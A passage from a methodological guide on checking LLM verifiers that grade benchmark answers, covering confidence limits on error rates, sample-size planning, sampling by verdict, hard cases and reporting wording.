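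They can also compare the old and new verdicts on all 20,000 answers without further labelling. If the two versions differ on 100 answers, or 0.5%, their error rates can't differ by more than 0.5 percentage points. So if the limit for the old version is 5.8%, the limit for the new version is 6.3%. People could label those 100 answers to find out which version makes fewer errors.

An unnoticed verifier update does the most damage when it happens after one model is graded and before another is, because the verifier's error rates may then differ between the two models. Researchers who have kept the first model's answers can grade them again with the new version.

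## Designing a check for large-scale use

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that researchers seldom justify the size of a validation sample and often use whichever answers are convenient. The paper proposes planning the size in advance, with a formula based on how well the model's ratings predict the human ones. After a perfect pilot sample, such a formula would presumably give a very small number of further human labels, because the predictions would seem never to fail. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the upper limits for a perfect sample. They can decide how much verifier error their purpose can tolerate and then label enough answers to rule out a higher error rate.

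### How much error the intended use can tolerate

A score differs from the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong verdicts, so reporting a score to within one point requires an error rate of at most 1%. Ranking two models is more demanding, because the verifier may err in one model's favour and against the other. The verifier's error rates on the two models must add up to less than the gap between their scores.

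| Intended use | Tolerable error rate | Answers to label, if no disagreements turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Report a score to within 2 points | 2% | 149 |
| Report a score to within 1 point | 1% | 299 |
| Confirm that a model with a 4-point lead is better | 2% for each model | 149 from each model |
| Confirm a 1-point improvement | 0.5% for each version | 598 from each version |

Each limit in the table has 95% confidence on its own. Having 95% confidence that the limits for both models hold requires 183 answers per model for the second-to-last row and 736 for the last.

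A small benchmark doesn't justify the largest human-checked samples. With 1,000 questions and a score of 80%, the choice of questions alone gives an error bar of ±2.5 points, so lowering the limit on the verifier's error rate from 1% to 0.5% would barely change the total uncertainty.

The requirement in the last row, 598 answers without a disagreement, is almost impossible to meet, because even the best verifiers in the comparisons with human graders disagreed with people on 1.1% to 1.3% of answers. But the calculation assumes the worst case, in which errors favour one version and penalise the other. Researchers can improve on this worst-case calculation if both versions answered the same questions.

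Suppose the two versions give identical final answers to 80% of the questions. If the verifier gives identical answers the same verdict, its errors on those questions cancel. The verdicts differ on another 5%, and people can label both answers to each of those questions. On the remaining 15%, the answers differ but the verdicts are the same. If people label 149 of these pairs and find no errors, undetected errors can change the gap between the versions by at most about 0.3 points, small enough to confirm a one-point improvement.

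### Planning for one or two disagreements

The sample sizes above assume complete agreement. If disagreements turn up, the same limit needs more labels:

| Disagreements | Answers needed for a 2% limit | Answers needed for a 1% limit | Limit after 299 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 236 | 473 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 313 | 628 | 2.1% |

Researchers who require perfect agreement on a sample will often reject a good verifier. A verifier that errs on 0.3% of answers, well below the 1% target, has a 41% chance of matching all 299 labels. If the researchers plan from the start to label 628 answers and allow up to two disagreements, the same verifier has a 71% chance of passing.

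The researchers have to choose the plan before they see any results. If they start with 299 answers, then extend the sample to 473 after one disagreement and to 628 after two, the verifier has three chances to pass. A verifier with an error rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. If the researchers have labelled 299 answers and found one disagreement, they can still report an upper limit of 1.6% on the error rate.

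The same sample sizes apply separately to correct and incorrect answers. To bound the rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance at 2% each, researchers need 149 correct answers and 149 incorrect ones, with no disagreements. If 80% of answers are correct, they would have to label about 745 random answers to find 149 incorrect ones. They can't take the incorrect answers only from those the verifier rejected, because that would exclude every incorrect answer it wrongly accepted.

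### Sampling by the verifier's verdict

The researchers can, however, draw a fixed number of accepted answers and a fixed number of rejected ones. The verifier has already given every answer a verdict, so finding them requires no human labels. This design measures how often accepted answers are correct and how often rejected answers are incorrect, but it does not directly measure sensitivity or specificity.

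To estimate the model's accuracy, the researchers weight the two groups by their size:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the acceptance rate, a is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and b is the share of rejected answers that are correct. Choi and colleagues use the general form of this formula for groups defined by a model's stated confidence. They point out that the confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the estimate relies only on random sampling within each group and on the group sizes. The same is true of verdicts, so the formula also works for a poor verifier.

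In the running example, the verifier accepted 16,000 of the 20,000 answers and rejected 4,000. Suppose people label 149 answers from each group and agree with every verdict. Then at most 2.0% of the accepted answers are incorrect, or about 320, and at most 2.0% of the rejected answers are correct, or about 80. The true accuracy is therefore at least 80% × 0.98 = 78.4% and at most 80% + 20% × 0.02 = 80.4%. Each limit holds separately with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in both limits together, the range widens to between 78.0% and 80.5%.

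In this design, a wrong acceptance would change the range more than a wrong rejection. One wrong acceptance among the 149 accepted answers would lower the bottom of the range from 78.4% to 77.5%. One wrong rejection would raise the top only from 80.4% to 80.6%, because rejected answers are a smaller group.

For a single score, a simple random sample is as good as sampling by verdict. If 299 random answers give no disagreements, the true accuracy is between 79% and 81%, an equally narrow range. Sampling by verdict is better when one verdict is rare or when researchers need a limit for one kind of verdict, for example because they plan to train on the accepted answers.

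Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately also works better for ranking models. Suppose the verifier scores model A at 80% and model B at 76%. It can create a false lead for A only by accepting A's wrong answers or rejecting B's correct ones, so researchers can label 149 of A's accepted answers and 149 of B's rejected ones. If the labels all match the verifier's decisions, A's accuracy is at least 78.4% and B's is at most 76.5%, so A leads by at least 1.9 points. With 149 random answers from each model instead, the limits on the error rates would add up to almost the entire 4-point gap.

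The check of *LongDS-Bench* shows why the weights matter. Xu and colleagues aimed for 225 accepted and 225 rejected answers, though their published table adds up to 229 and 221. People judged 207 of the 229 accepted answers correct (90.4%) and 9 of the 221 rejected ones (4.1%). The five models scored 41.0% on average, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 39.5%. This estimate is approximate because the sample has equal numbers of answers from six subject areas of very different sizes.

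When the sample is weighted to match the benchmark, the verifier's sensitivity is 93.9% and its specificity is 93.5%, so it is about equally good with correct and incorrect answers. The weights are needed because accepted answers make up about half of the sample but only 41% of the benchmark. Calculating directly from that table, without weights, gives 95.8% and 90.6%, which wrongly suggests that the verifier is clearly better with correct answers.

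The shares a and b apply only to the set of answers that was sampled. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that reusing them gives biased estimates when the new answers have a different true accuracy. For example, when the earlier verifier, with 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity, checks a model with 80% accuracy, a is 97.5% and b is 8.2%. The same verifier scores a model with 50% accuracy at 54%. If researchers apply the old shares to that score, they get 56.4%, which is further from the truth than the raw score.

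### The procedure in order

1. Write down the intended use, the tolerable error rate, the sample size and the number of disagreements allowed.

2. Freeze the verifier. This includes the prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the program that reads the verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning the judge on data separate from the human-labelled sample. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckerBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents write bug-finding programs, also save a digital fingerprint of every submission. They keep the judge's first valid decision and never ask again because a score was low.

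3. Draw a fresh random sample that covers every model and question type. The 300 answers used to check the verifier in *AMA-Bench* all came from one model, GPT-5.2, so they don't show how the verifier handles the other models' answers. Xu and colleagues took 90 answers from each of five models. If groups of different sizes contribute equal numbers, the researchers have to weight the results, as with the verdicts above. They should also draw only one answer per question, since errors on the same question tend to occur together.

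4. Have two people label every answer blind, with the name of the model hidden as well. They should follow the same written conventions as the verifier on rounding, units and missing answers. At a minute per answer, two people need about ten hours in total for 298 answers. In the *LongDS-Bench* check, only one person labelled each answer, so the 31 disagreements may include human mistakes. He and colleagues had three people label each of 600 items, and they were not unanimous on 57.

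5. Have a third person settle the disagreements between the two labellers, still without seeing the verdict. After this, the labels should stay fixed. If the researchers want to re-examine mismatches with the verifier, they should re-examine a random set of matches as well and publish the results from before and after. Labellers should also flag reference answers that look wrong, and the researchers should count these separately.

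6. Publish all four cells of the table, the way the sample was drawn, how often the two labellers disagreed, and the upper limits. For one of the judge's tasks, He and colleagues report 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.76. They also published the four cells, which show that the judge accepted 7 of the 37 submissions that people rejected.

7. Check again after any change to the verifier, and for every new model or type of question. A repeat check can be smaller. If the error rate has risen to 5%, a sample of 59 answers has a 95% chance of revealing at least one error.

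*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* suggests at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study. That may be enough for the paper's purpose of correcting an average score with human labels, but it is too few to show that a verifier rarely errs. Even if a verifier matches all 30 labels, its error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

### A separate set of hard cases

Even a random sample of 299 answers will probably miss a problem that affects one answer in 1,000. Researchers should therefore also collect cases that a verifier is likely to misjudge, such as intervals written as inequalities, lists in a different order, values just inside and outside the rounding tolerance, and responses in which the model corrects itself halfway through. They can add wrong answers made by altering correct ones.

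Hard cases should be kept separate from the random sample. If the researchers added 50 of them to 299 random answers, and the verifier misjudged five hard cases and no random answers, the combined error rate of 1.4% would not describe any real set of answers. Reporting hard cases by type is more useful, for example "accepted 3 of 10 intervals with a wrong endpoint". The researchers can then search the 20,000 answers for similar cases and have people grade those.

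A verifier can fail some hard cases and still be good enough for the benchmark, if such cases are rare there.

### Exact rules, human review and direct auditing

Exact rules can grade the answers first, so that the verifier checks only those the rules don't accept. Rules that accept 86% of correct answers, as in the mathematics tests described earlier, would accept roughly 13,800 of the 20,000 answers in the running example and leave about 6,200 for the verifier.

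This makes the verifier easier to check, because it could be wrong on 3.2% of the remaining answers and still add only 1 percentage point to the overall error rate. That means 92 labels without a disagreement would be enough, instead of 299. About 59 of the 92 would be incorrect answers, because the rules have already removed most of the correct ones. The sample must come from the remaining answers, since they are probably harder to judge and good results on all 20,000 could hide poor results on them. The rules also need their own check, because an error rate of 1% would mean 138 wrong acceptances.

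People can also review the verdicts the verifier is least confident in. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a similar system with a stronger language model in place of the human reviewer. JEV, a cheap model that returns a verdict with a probability, judged every item first. If its confidence was below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra made the decision instead. In most of the tests, the models chose the better of two responses. Of 1,610 such pairs, 31.5% went to GPT-6 Astra, and these included 85% of the pairs JEV had judged wrongly.

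On two harder sets of questions, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to pass on 74% of the pairs. Li and colleagues had set the thresholds in advance with 100 labelled pairs from each set. They recommend choosing a threshold at which even a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy is acceptable. In simulations with about 100 labels, this method reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

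Li and colleagues did not test a final stage of human review. People would probably correct most errors among the uncertain verdicts but would never see the confident ones. On text without a reference answer, JEV's confidence didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all, so the confident verdicts need a random sample of their own. If people review the 2,000 least certain verdicts in the running example, then label a random 299 of the other 18,000 and find no errors, the limit on the overall error rate is about 0.9%. Labeling 299 random answers without any review gives a limit of 1%, so the review barely lowers the limit even if it removes many errors.

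The simplest alternative is direct auditing, which needs no verifier. It is unbiased even on material that no verifier handles well, but imprecise. With 299 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the error bar is ±4.5 points. Reducing it to ±1 point for the 20,000 answers would take about 4,700 labels. Direct auditing is still usually a better choice than a judge without a reference answer, since Choi and colleagues found that few of those judges saved any labels.

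Dividing the answers into groups by the model's own confidence can make direct auditing slightly more precise if larger groups get more labels. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, simple random sampling would have given a typical error of about 2.8 points. Choi and colleagues' typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, but 4.6 points when they gave every group the same number of labels.

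For short answers with a reference, it is probably best to apply exact rules first and then a verifier. If a pilot sample shows that the verifier often errs, or if the benchmark has only a few hundred answers, people may as well label the answers themselves.

### Wording the result

A report should give the limit next to the agreement figure and specify which answers it covers. For the sample of 50, a suitable wording would be:

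The verifier matched blind human labels on all 50 answers in a random sample of the 20,000. Humans judged 40 of the 50 correct and 10 incorrect. On the full set, the verifier's disagreement rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and it could be accepting up to 25.9% of incorrect answers (separate one-sided 95% confidence limits).

For the larger design, with an invented result for the hard cases:

The verifier accepted 80% of the 20,000 answers. Two people labelled 149 accepted and 149 rejected answers blind, and a third settled their disagreements. The final labels matched every verdict, which puts the model's accuracy on the 20,000 answers between 78.4% and 80.4% (each limit at 95% confidence), assuming the reference answers are correct. The verifier misjudged 7 of 60 hard cases, which the researchers chose separately and did not use to calculate these limits.
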